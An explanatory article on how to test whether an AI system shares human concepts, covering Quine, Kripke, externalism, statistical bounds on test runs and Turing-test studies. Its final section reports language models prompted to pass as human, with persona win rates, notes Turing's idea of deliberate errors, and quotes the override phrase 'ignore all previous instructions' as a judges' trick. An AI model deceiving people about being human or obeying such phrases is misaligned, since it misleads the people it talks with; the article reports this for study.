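# Verifying that an AI system shares human concepts, and the limits of conversational tests

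## What a concept is and what it means to share one

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text. People who talk with one usually assume that words like "cup", "promise" and "harm" mean the same thing when the model uses them as when a person does. Researchers in AI safety, philosophy and cognitive science have asked how to check that assumption, and how far conversation alone can test it. Any answer requires a view of what concepts are and what it takes for two speakers to share one.

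Most cognitive scientists treat a concept as a mental representation. Researchers who study animals often use a less demanding standard. According to the *Concepts* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they often ask whether an animal's behaviour generalises across a whole category. This usage also suits machines, because it doesn't require settling first whether a machine has a mind. In this sense, a concept is whatever lets a person or a system sort cases, draw inferences and act consistently.

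### A crisp concept and a vague one

Two people are second cousins if their closest common ancestors are great-grandparents of both. Anyone with a complete family tree can apply this rule. Philosophers describe such a rule as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning that every case must meet each condition and anything that meets all of them is a case. In *Word Meanings*, a survey of vocabulary research, Anderson and Nagy (1989) give "orphan" and "bachelor" as further examples.

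Even a clear definition can have doubtful cases. In their Stanford course slides, *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning*, Jurafsky and Matsumoto (2017) define a bachelor as an unmarried adult male human, then ask about a monk and about a man who has lived happily with his girlfriend for thirty years. Both men meet every condition, yet it feels odd to call either a bachelor.

The word "cup" is vague. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. According to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), people named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed a good deal about the shapes in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl but too wide for a cup.

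Labov turned his results into a formula, which Jurafsky and Matsumoto reproduce. Let *r* be how far a round vessel's depth-to-width ratio is from 1. People call the vessel a cup when *r* is at or below a first limit *a*. Between *a* and a second limit *b*, they do so with probability (*b* − *r*)/(*b* − *a*), which falls from 1 to 0 as *r* rises. Each cup-like feature, such as a handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks, raises *a*, so a vessel with a handle can be squatter than one without and still be called a cup. If the vessel holds food, people call it a bowl.

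### Three things two speakers can share

Two people who both seem to use "second cousin" correctly may have any of three things in common.

They may pick out the same things. At a wedding somebody says "my second cousin is the one by the piano", and the hearer looks at the right woman. Anderson and Nagy use "reference" for what a word picks out on a particular occasion. Shared reference is the easiest of the three to achieve, because the hearer could believe that "second cousin" means any distant relative and still look at the right woman.

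Two speakers may share a concept's extension, the set of all cases to which it applies, including cases nobody has encountered. Anderson and Nagy observe that a speaker could not store the extension of "apple" as a list, since it includes next year's crop. Speakers must have some basis for deciding what belongs, and that basis can differ from one speaker to another.

Sharing a concept can also mean drawing the same inferences. "Triangle" and "closed three-sided figure" apply to the same shapes, but the first brings angles to mind and the second brings sides. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) retells a starker case from research on children. A young child and an adult watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. Both see the same thing, but the child concludes that the tall glass holds more.

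A shared extension is the hardest of the three to confirm from ordinary conversation, because people usually talk about ordinary cases. Suppose Anna counts only descent by birth when she calls people second cousins, while Ben goes by legal parenthood.

| Is this person your second cousin? | Anna (birth) | Ben (legal parenthood) |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter of your mother's first cousin | yes | yes |
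| Your own first cousin's son | no | no |
| Your sister's daughter | no | no |
| A boy whom your mother's first cousin adopted | no | yes |
| A girl born to your mother's first cousin, whom strangers adopted as a baby | yes | no |

Anna and Ben could discuss their families for years without reaching the last two rows. Asking for definitions might not help, since both would answer that second cousins "have the same great-grandparents", and the whole difference sits inside the word "have". For drawing up a seating plan they share the concept. For carrying out a will that leaves money "to my second cousins" they may not. So it makes sense to tie sharing to a purpose: two speakers share a concept if they agree on its use closely enough for that purpose, including on cases they have never discussed. (Philosophers have an old doubt about whether any finite amount of talk could rule out every hidden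 difference of this kind.)

### Human concepts and machine concepts

A language model learns words differently from a child. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Then people rank samples of its output, and the developers train a second program to score output as those people did and adjust the language model to earn higher scores. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rane and colleagues point out that it targets the model's behaviour. Raters reward answers they like, and nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect the model's concepts, or whether they make those concepts more human.

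Human and machine concepts are usually pictured as two overlapping sets, H for the concepts that humans have and M for those that machines have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) adopts this picture from earlier work by Kim. Some concepts lie only in H and others only in M. The paper illustrates machine-only concepts with move 37 of the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players found AlphaGo's move very surprising, and the program may have chosen it using a general pattern that no human had thought of. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can learn such concepts.

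Hewitt and colleagues predict that even the concepts humans and AI systems seem to share will turn out to differ when examined closely. They cite a single unit in one network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Its discoverers named it the "sentiment neuron", which encourages people to assume that it tracks what humans mean by sentiment.

They also describe the opposing view that the gap will close by itself as models grow. Within a few years models went from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code, and on this view the overlap will keep growing until nothing lies outside it. They reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, which no human concept would explain. They add that systems better than any human will probably widen the gap, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what such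 systems do.

Neither side has measured the overlap. Hewitt and colleagues say that the difference between human and machine concepts is their premise. The opposing view extrapolates from performance, but people can perform equally well without sharing concepts, as Anna and Ben would in a quiz on ordinary families. The picture of an overlap is also a problem in itself, because if any discoverable difference puts a concept outside the overlap, then two people share very few concepts too.

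### How much people differ from one another

Labov's experiments with vessels showed that different people draw a concept's boundary in different places. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that the boundary also shifts within one person. They asked people whether various items belonged to categories such as "fruit", then asked again some weeks later. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* recounts that the same people often contradicted their earlier answers on borderline items such as the tomato.

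*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to count the variants of a common concept. The researchers gave each of 1,799 people online a single target word, either an animal such as "finch" or an American politician. Each person saw 36 pairs of other animals (or politicians) and chose the member of each pair that was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. The researchers sorted people into groups by their answers, using a statistical method that favours few groups but does not fix the number in advance. With about a hundred people per word, they found between 5 and 13 groups for the animal words and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people were in the same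 group was 14 to 70% for animals and 13 to 33% for politicians.

A second experiment used yes-or-no questions about features ("Is a finch smart?") and produced similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues report that average agreement between people in the first experiment was 50%, ranging from 33 to 62% across words, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures cannot be plain rates of agreement, because if a share *p* of people pick one of two answers, two people chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The results on groups are safer to rely on.

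The study measured similarity judgements, which come closest to testing for shared inferences. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would still, presumably, point at the same birds in a zoo. So the large numbers of groups do not mean that people apply the word "penguin" to different animals, but they do give people less reason to assume that others agree with them. Participants also guessed how many people out of a hundred would answer as they did. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else had given. A tester this poor at noticing differences from other humans will probably not be much better at noticing differences from a machine.

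Later work separates the public concept from each person's private understanding of it, which may be partial or mistaken. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, review earlier studies and report low agreement both on what defines a concept and on what falls under it, even among experts in a field. People agree more about things they can see and touch than about abstract and social concepts. In their own study, 125 people wrote short definitions, and software turned each definition into a sentence embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers used these embeddings to predict each participant's own judgements of what fell under the concept. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 89% set by the participants' own consistency. A person's definition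 is a rather weak guide to how they sort cases, at least when software is used to interpret the definition.

Durstewitz (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, extends the method to test whether a language model falls within the range of human variation. For two responses with embeddings **v** and **w**, each scaled to length 1, the distance is (1 − **v**·**w**)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. Computing this distance for every pair of people gives the normal range of human disagreement about the concept. The same distance is then computed between the model's response and each person's. If these model-to-human distances are larger on average than chance draws from the human-to-human distances would produce, the model lies outside ordinary human variation.

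This is the right comparison, but a good score would be easy to misread. A typical answer is closer, on average, to people's answers than those answers are to one another. A model that gives the most typical answer would therefore look more human than most people, however it handled an unusual case such as an adopted second cousin.

### Concepts before values

Shared concepts matter in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Most discussion of alignment concerns values, but Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to come first, because people state values and instructions in terms of concepts. Their child and adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still quarrel because they disagree about which glass holds more. Similarly, a machine told to avoid hitting pedestrians may still hit one if its concept of a pedestrian is incomplete. Rane and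 colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and they attribute her death to the system having no concept of crossing anywhere else. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background.

Both examples follow the pattern in the table above, with agreement on common cases and failure on a rarer one. But they involve perception in systems that held no conversations, so we cannot infer from them how often modern language models have such gaps. The word "before" may also be too strong, since people who disagree about many concepts still share values and write laws together. The argument establishes only that an instruction can be no more reliable than the agreement on the words in it.

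That result is a problem for words such as "fair" and "harm", because people vary most on abstract and social concepts. A system's concept of "fair" could fall well within the human range and still be far from what the person giving the instruction meant.

Rane and colleagues propose that researchers measure how much understanding people ordinarily share of a concept like "apple" (what it looks like, how it feels to bite one, how the word is used in a sentence) and require at least as much of a machine. They would, however, require stronger evidence from the machine than people require of each other. Two strangers can assume much about what the other's words mean because they have similar bodies and learned their language through similar experiences. A person talking with a language model can't assume this for the same reasons.

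## How far questions and answers can fix a meaning

A tester who can't take shared meanings for granted must first decide what would count as a pass. The ideal test would be a set of questions that only someone with the right concept could answer correctly. But the philosophers W. V. O. Quine, in 1960, and Saul Kripke, in 1982, argued that no set of answers can settle what a speaker means. Their arguments raise two problems for testing chatbots, which call for different responses.

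### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to a rabbit of another colour, asks "Gavagai?" and hears "Evet". She asks again in front of an owl and hears "York". All her evidence consists of answers like these.

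A second translator proposes that "gavagai" means "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Every answer fits his proposal equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an ear attached to it. The first translator might try to refute him by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. A yes seems to favour whole rabbits, since the ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit. But her question uses the speaker's expression for "is the same as", which she also had to translate, and that expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a rival translator can always adjust the rest of his translation to fit the speaker's answers, however odd the result.

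Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, because he held that a speaker's observable behaviour contains all the facts about meaning. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about what the theories describe. Quine answered that rival translations would remain even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature, so nothing in nature could decide between them. Other critics, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, pointed out that the argument also applies to a person's own words. If the argument is sound, there is no fact about whether you mean rabbits or rabbit parts by "rabbit", which is very hard to believe.

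A tester can leave this dispute open, because once the second translator has made all his adjustments, the two translators expect the same answer to every question. If sharing a concept means agreeing on its use closely enough for some purpose, a difference that never affects use can't prevent sharing. Quine's student Donald Davidson wasn't troubled by such differences either. He noted that if "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. He compared choosing between such schemes to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

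### Addition and quaddition

Kripke's problem is more serious for a tester, because his rival interpretations lead to different answers in cases that nobody has tried yet. He drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defined a function, "quus" or quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out as follows:

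*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer by addition | Answer by quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A system could give the correct sum for all 3,249 (57 × 57) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and still be quadding. Testing every pair up to 1,000 would rule out quaddition but not a similar function that departs from addition at 1,001. Infinitely many functions agree with any finite number of examples, and Kripke observes, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that in the past he gave himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function he meant.

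Asking the system for its rule instead leaves the same doubt about the words in its answer. Suppose it says that to add *x* and *y* you count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. Kripke's imaginary sceptic then suggests that by "count" the speaker means "quount", which matches counting only for the heaps that have come up so far. Any explanation of "count" will use further words that raise the same doubt. Anna and Ben had this trouble over second cousins, when they gave the same definition but understood "have" differently.

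#### Would it help to look inside?

Someone testing an AI system can examine its internals, which Quine's translator could not do with a speaker. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares two ways of interpreting an unknown mind from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only behaviour, while David Lewis, in 1974, allowed all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers proposes a version for AI that starts from the computational facts, such as a network's structure, weights, activations and history, to which researchers have almost complete access.

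Access to an AI system's internals weakens Quine's argument, which counted only behaviour as evidence. It doesn't answer Kripke, whose sceptic grants us every fact about the speaker's mind and behaviour and still asks which of them makes it true that the speaker meant addition. Kripke rejected the reply that the speaker is, in effect, a machine that embodies addition. Physical machines break down, and we can call an output of 5 for 68 + 57 a breakdown only if we already know which function the machine is supposed to compute.

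Philosophers have put more effort into another reply, that what speakers mean depends on how they would answer as well as how they have answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the difficulties. One is that some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in, so there is no answer that person would give. Simon Blackburn responded that a glass is disposed to break at Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same kind of object there, whereas a person able to handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

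The same reply, that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means, has trouble accounting for mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry says that 19 and 19 make 28. On this view, she has made no mistake and has correctly computed some other function. A tester can't tell from one such answer whether a system has slipped or follows a different rule. But if the system also says that 27 and 35 make 52, and that 48 and 14 make 52, then it is consistently leaving out the carry. A tester who knows this pattern can predict the system's answers better than one who knows only that it got something wrong.

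#### Agreement in enough cases

Few philosophers accept that nobody ever means anything. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker called the argument nihilism and said it refutes itself, since it would deprive its own words of meaning. Kripke also thought the conclusion intolerable. He found a solution in Wittgenstein that doesn't rely on a special fact about what Jones means. On this solution, people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and his wrong answers are not often as bizarre as 5 for 68 + 57.

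Blackburn objected that a whole community has also given only finitely many answers, so the community could be quadding too. This is a good objection to the solution as a theory of what meaning is, but a weaker one to its use as a working standard, since people already rely on something like it when they judge one another. A tester who adopts this standard has to say how many cases are enough.

### Why people understand one another anyway

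Quine accepted that people translate successfully, and thought they do it by assuming the speaker is much like themselves. Neil Wilson had named this the principle of charity in 1959. In Quine's version, if a translation has the speaker saying many silly things, the translation is probably wrong. The translator picks "rabbit" over "rabbit part" because she herself would speak of rabbits.

Davidson gave charity a larger role. What a person says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose a stranger says "Es regnet" while it is raining nearby. The interpreter assumes that she has noticed the rain and believes that it is raining. On that assumption, he can infer that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. He then checks this on other days and in other sentences with the same words. Davidson wanted the interpreter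 to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, which sometimes means crediting her with a false belief, whereas Quine wanted the translator to make as many of her statements true as possible.

Davidson accepted that the principle of charity leaves some choices open. If someone calls emeralds "blue", we may say that she means green by "blue", or that she means blue and is wrong about emeralds. He thought either interpretation would work if we applied it consistently. Testers face the same choice whenever a system gives a wrong answer. If a system denies that an adopted boy is your second cousin, it may count only relationships by birth, or it may count legal parenthood too but be wrong about adoption law. The difference doesn't matter if testers only care about the verdict on the boy, but anyone who wants to repair the system would also need to ask it about adoption law.

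#### What carries over to a machine

Charity depends on the speaker being roughly rational. Chalmers thinks we can reasonably expect AI systems to be rational in a minimal sense, in that a system with a goal will tend to act in ways that, according to its model of the world, will achieve that goal. Acting this way is nearly part of what it means to have a goal, and Chalmers uses "goal" so broadly that even a thermostat has one. He also warns that other principles of human psychology may not hold for a given AI system, so applying them could mislead us. An interpreter may assume that the system's answers are somewhat coherent, but not that it finds the same things obvious that humans do.

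Davidson's interpreter also needs to share surroundings with the speaker. He can connect "Es regnet" with rain because they are both standing in it. A system that receives only text shares no such surroundings with its tester. The tester can type that it is raining, but then the system's only evidence about rain is the words whose meaning is in question. Pictures and sensors restore some of the shared surroundings, which may help a good deal with concepts such as "cup" but helps less with concepts such as "promise".

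Shared human nature is the hardest support to replace. People don't seriously consider rabbit parts or quaddition, because these strike everyone as unnatural. A child who has done a few dozen sums goes on as the teacher would. We have some reason to expect the same of a language model, since it learned by predicting what people write, and people don't write quus-like arithmetic. But the image classifier that applied "wolf" to pictures with snow in them had learned a pattern that no child would take to be the point of the lesson. Likewise, assuming that a speaker follows the simplest rule that fits is sensible when the speaker finds the same kinds of rules simple as we do. The rules that are simple for a neural network may be different.

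Charity can also hide the conceptual differences a tester is looking for. A charitable interpreter looks for readings on which the speaker makes sense and mostly agrees with us. This is usually right in conversation, but in a test it leads the tester to treat a strange answer as a normal one that was loosely worded. It seems better for testers to use only as much charity as they need to make sense of the answers, and to ask a follow-up question whenever they are tempted to read an odd answer as a sensible one.

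### Borrowing a concept from a community

Externalists about meaning think that a speaker's thoughts and answers cannot fully settle what her words mean, because meaning also depends on the world and on other speakers. Hilary Putnam argued for this in 1975 with the example of Twin Earth, which Chalmers retells. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. An Earthling's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ, even if neither knows any chemistry and both would answer every question alike.

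Tyler Burge applied the idea to the community in 1979. He described a man who thinks that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man has a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true one about some private condition of his own. When a doctor corrects him, he accepts that he has misapplied the word. This willingness to defer gives him the same concept as the doctor, although he understands it less well. Most people have concepts such as "virus" through the same kind of deference.

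The argument extends to machines. A chatbot that gives medical advice has never had a headache, but "headache" is an English word with an established meaning, and the chatbot relies on what people tell it about their heads and (if it works well) adjusts its use of the word when they correct it. Or suppose a chatbot omits adopted children from a list of second cousins, and includes them from then on after a lawyer corrects it. If deference is enough for Burge's patient, there seems to be no reason it shouldn't be enough for the chatbot.

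Some defenders of this argument restrict it to systems whose task concerns something other than text. They reason that a program that only continues sentences needs information about words, while one that must reach correct diagnoses needs information about bodies. This restriction has become harder to apply now that developers train the same language model first to continue text and then to give useful answers.

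Other externalists go further and allow that a machine's states get their meaning in ways that have no human counterpart. A state might stand for whatever training gave it the function of tracking, which could be something no English word refers to. People might still find ways to communicate with such a system, but the tester could no longer take its use of the word "harm" as a sign that it had borrowed the community's concept.

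Putnam and Davidson themselves doubted that a machine which only exchanges text has enough contact with things to refer to them. Others object that deferring to a community requires intending to speak as it does, and that a text predictor has no such intentions and no location for words like "here" to refer to. A defender of the appeal to deference can answer that it requires only a disposition to follow correct usage, which one can observe without settling whether the system has a mind. Chalmers argues that if meaning depends on the environment, even complete knowledge of a system's internal states may not reveal what it is thinking about. He suggests adding facts about the environment when they are available. When they aren't, an interpreter can consider only the part of the meaning that does depend on internal states, or replace a word like "water" with a description such as "the clear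 liquid around here", usually without losing much.

Even if externalism is correct, it allows a speaker to have a concept and apply it badly. Testers usually need to know how a system will apply a concept, so establishing that the system has it isn't enough. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis but wrongly applies it to his thigh. Similarly, a car's software could have the concept of a pedestrian because the people who labelled its training data have it, and still fail to brake for a woman crossing away from a crosswalk.

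One useful test is to correct the system, then see whether it applies the correction to new cases and whether it still does so in a later conversation. The tester should also offer some wrong corrections, because a system that accepts those too is following whoever spoke last rather than the community.

### What a run of correct answers is worth

No number of correct answers can prove that the system shares the tester's concept. But if the tester draws questions at random from a defined pool of cases, a run of correct answers can put a likely upper limit on how often the two would disagree about cases in that pool.

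Let *e* be the share of cases in the pool on which the system would disagree with the tester. One random question produces agreement with probability 1 − *e*. If the draws are independent, *n* questions all produce agreement with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The larger *e* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. For a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of *e* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

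(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so *ne* is about 3 and *e* is about 3/*n*. The exact solution, *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is always slightly below 3/*n*, so the approximation is cautious.

| Questions passed without error | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
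| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

If a system matches human answers on ten questions drawn at random from a pool, the 95% upper confidence bound on its disagreement rate across the pool is still about a quarter. With 300 matching answers, the bound is about 1%, since a system that disagreed on 1% of the pool would get through 300 questions without a disagreement only 4.9% of the time. A single disagreement among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses. It isn't the probability that this system's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

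#### Where the bound stops

The bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If the tester draws pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, a quadding system passes every time, and the bound is correct because the rate of disagreement within that pool is zero. If the tester draws from 0 to 99, only 3,249 of the 10,000 pairs have both numbers below 57, and quaddition gives the wrong answer on all the others. Three questions would then catch it about 97% of the time.

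Suppose Anna tests whether Ben shares an everyday concept of hers by asking him 300 random questions about families. One family question in 1,000 depends on an adoption, and they disagree on all of those and no others. The chance that the test includes none of them is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so Anna would probably find no disagreements and correctly conclude that they disagree on less than 1% of cases. But if they then work for a lawyer who handles disputed wills, where half of the questions depend on an adoption, they will disagree half the time.

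If the cases in use differ from the test cases by a known amount, the tester can correct for the difference. When no case comes up more than *w* times as often in use as in the test, the rate of disagreement in use is at most *w* times the rate in the test. After 300 clean passes, a system could still disagree with its users about 10% of the time if they ask about certain cases up to ten times as often as the tester did. If the test pool left out a kind of case, no value of *w* is large enough, and the 300 passes give no bound. The calculation also assumes that the system answers the same way in the test as in use.

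Vague concepts make testing harder because the tester has no fixed answers to compare with the AI's. People in Marti and colleagues' study changed their answer to a repeated question often enough that a tester judging similarity would probably contradict himself at least once in 300 questions.

### Standards a tester can choose

Questions can't guarantee that the system will match human use in every case. People don't meet that standard with one another either, and a tester who insists on it will fail every system.

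For many purposes a low rate of disagreement is enough. To test for this, the tester needs a description of the cases that will come up in use, a way of drawing from them at random, and agreed answers. The system must then answer about 3/*e* questions in a row correctly, where *e* is the rate of disagreement the tester can tolerate. For a seating plan, 5% might be acceptable, and 60 questions about ordinary families would establish it. However, testers rarely draw cases at random, and instead make up whatever questions come to mind, mostly about typical cases. Testing with a few keystones, which are questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer, relies on the system's mistakes resembling human ones.

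For a vague concept such as "cup", a more sensible requirement is that the system disagree with people no more often than people disagree with one another. The tester then also has to measure how often people disagree. If two people differ on about 10% of cases, estimating a rate of that size to within 3 percentage points takes nearly 400 questions.

Kripke's standard is agreement in enough cases with no bizarre errors, so the kind of error matters as well as the number. If we only count disagreements, answering 28 to 19 + 19 is as bad as answering 5 to 68 + 57. Kripke would forgive the 28 as a slip in a familiar procedure, but he would start to doubt that someone who often gave answers like the 5 was adding at all. To apply his standard, testers have to read the wrong answers as well as count them, and they should decide before the test which kinds of error would be disqualifying.

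If rare cases carry most of the risk, as they do with the will, each kind needs its own sample. Suppose a lawyer lists five kinds of doubtful relative, including children the family adopted and children it gave up for adoption. Using the 95% formula five times would leave up to a 25% chance that at least one of the five bounds was wrong. To be 95% confident of all five, the lawyer needs 99% confidence in each. Reaching a bound of 1% then takes about 460 questions of each kind, all answered without an error, or 2,300 in total. This is practical with a machine, which doesn't get tired. Drawing up the list is harder, because a lawyer knows from past disputes where people disagree about what "second cousin" means, but has no comparable record for a machine.

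## Judging by open conversation

Most people who wonder whether a chatbot understands them talk with it and notice whether anything sounds wrong. Few testers will write 2,300 questions about families to find out. The Turing test, the oldest formal test of machine intelligence, also relies on conversation.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it absurd to settle the meanings of "machine" and "think" by something like an opinion poll. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as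 before.

In the version of the Turing test researchers usually run today, a person and a machine each try to convince a judge that they are the human. Popular accounts often add that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out that these figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about how machines would perform around the year 2000.

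Turing reasoned that if people can't tell the machine's conversation from a person's, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He chose written questions because they could cover almost any field of human activity and leave out irrelevant things such as looks. One sample question in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621 instead of 105721, having made the ordinary human mistake of forgetting to carry a 1. Turing later explains that a machine should make mistakes on purpose because perfect arithmetic would give it away, so even a machine that shares our concept of addition does better in the game if it sometimes gets sums wrong.

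The game can be run with two parties or three. In the two-party version, the judge talks with one partner and says whether it is a person. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. The three-party version is usually harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

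Turing's paper leaves many details of the test open. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* interprets it as letting the judge talk for as long as he likes and having many judges repeat the test, but most experimenters end the conversation after a few minutes. Judges may be students, paid online workers or language models, as in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged alongside people.

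### ELIZA

A much simpler program had already shown how easily people credit a machine with understanding. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for keywords in what a person typed and built a reply using a rule attached to each keyword. In its best-known version, it played a psychiatrist. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) explains its tricks. When someone mentioned a mother, the program might ask to hear more about the family. It changed "my" to "your" and repeated the person's sentence as a question. If it found no keyword, it ignored the sentence and returned to something the person had said earlier.

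A reply about the family makes ELIZA seem to know that mothers are relatives. But if you asked it whether the daughter of your mother's first cousin is your second cousin, it would presumably find the word "mother" and ask about your family again. Its role as a psychiatrist hides this ignorance. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's later explanation that a psychiatrist can ask a patient about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without anyone wondering why such a clever man knows nothing about it. A partner who only asks questions never has to say which cases a concept covers, so a tester can't find a disagreement without making the system judge specific cases.

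People's reactions to ELIZA startled Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He had never claimed that it understood anyone. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that whether a level of understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines can reach absolute understanding. By that standard, ELIZA was adequate for little more than keeping someone talking.

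### Judges against language models

Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the three-party game with 126 students in San Diego and 158 online workers. In each round, a judge held two text conversations on a split screen, one with another participant and one with an AI system. After up to five minutes, the judge said which was the human. Each participant was the judge in four rounds and the human conversation partner in four others.

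The AI witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. ELIZA was included to check the judges, because if they couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot the other systems would mean little.

All the language models received a basic prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background, such as recent news. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the AI system as the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

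| AI witness | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Overall, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it used the persona and in 36% when it did not. The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in most games.

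Jones and Bergen also sorted the judges' questions by type. In 61% of games the judge made small talk about topics such as jobs and daily activities, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected to matter. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style.

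A five-minute game is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and games fixed at fifteen minutes. GPT-5, which took GPT-4.5's place in the experiment and used the same persona, won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time did not help the judges spot the language models.

#### A Finnish repeat and a personal one

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, because there is far less Finnish text to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as a Finn, then had 36 people judge it against other participants. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

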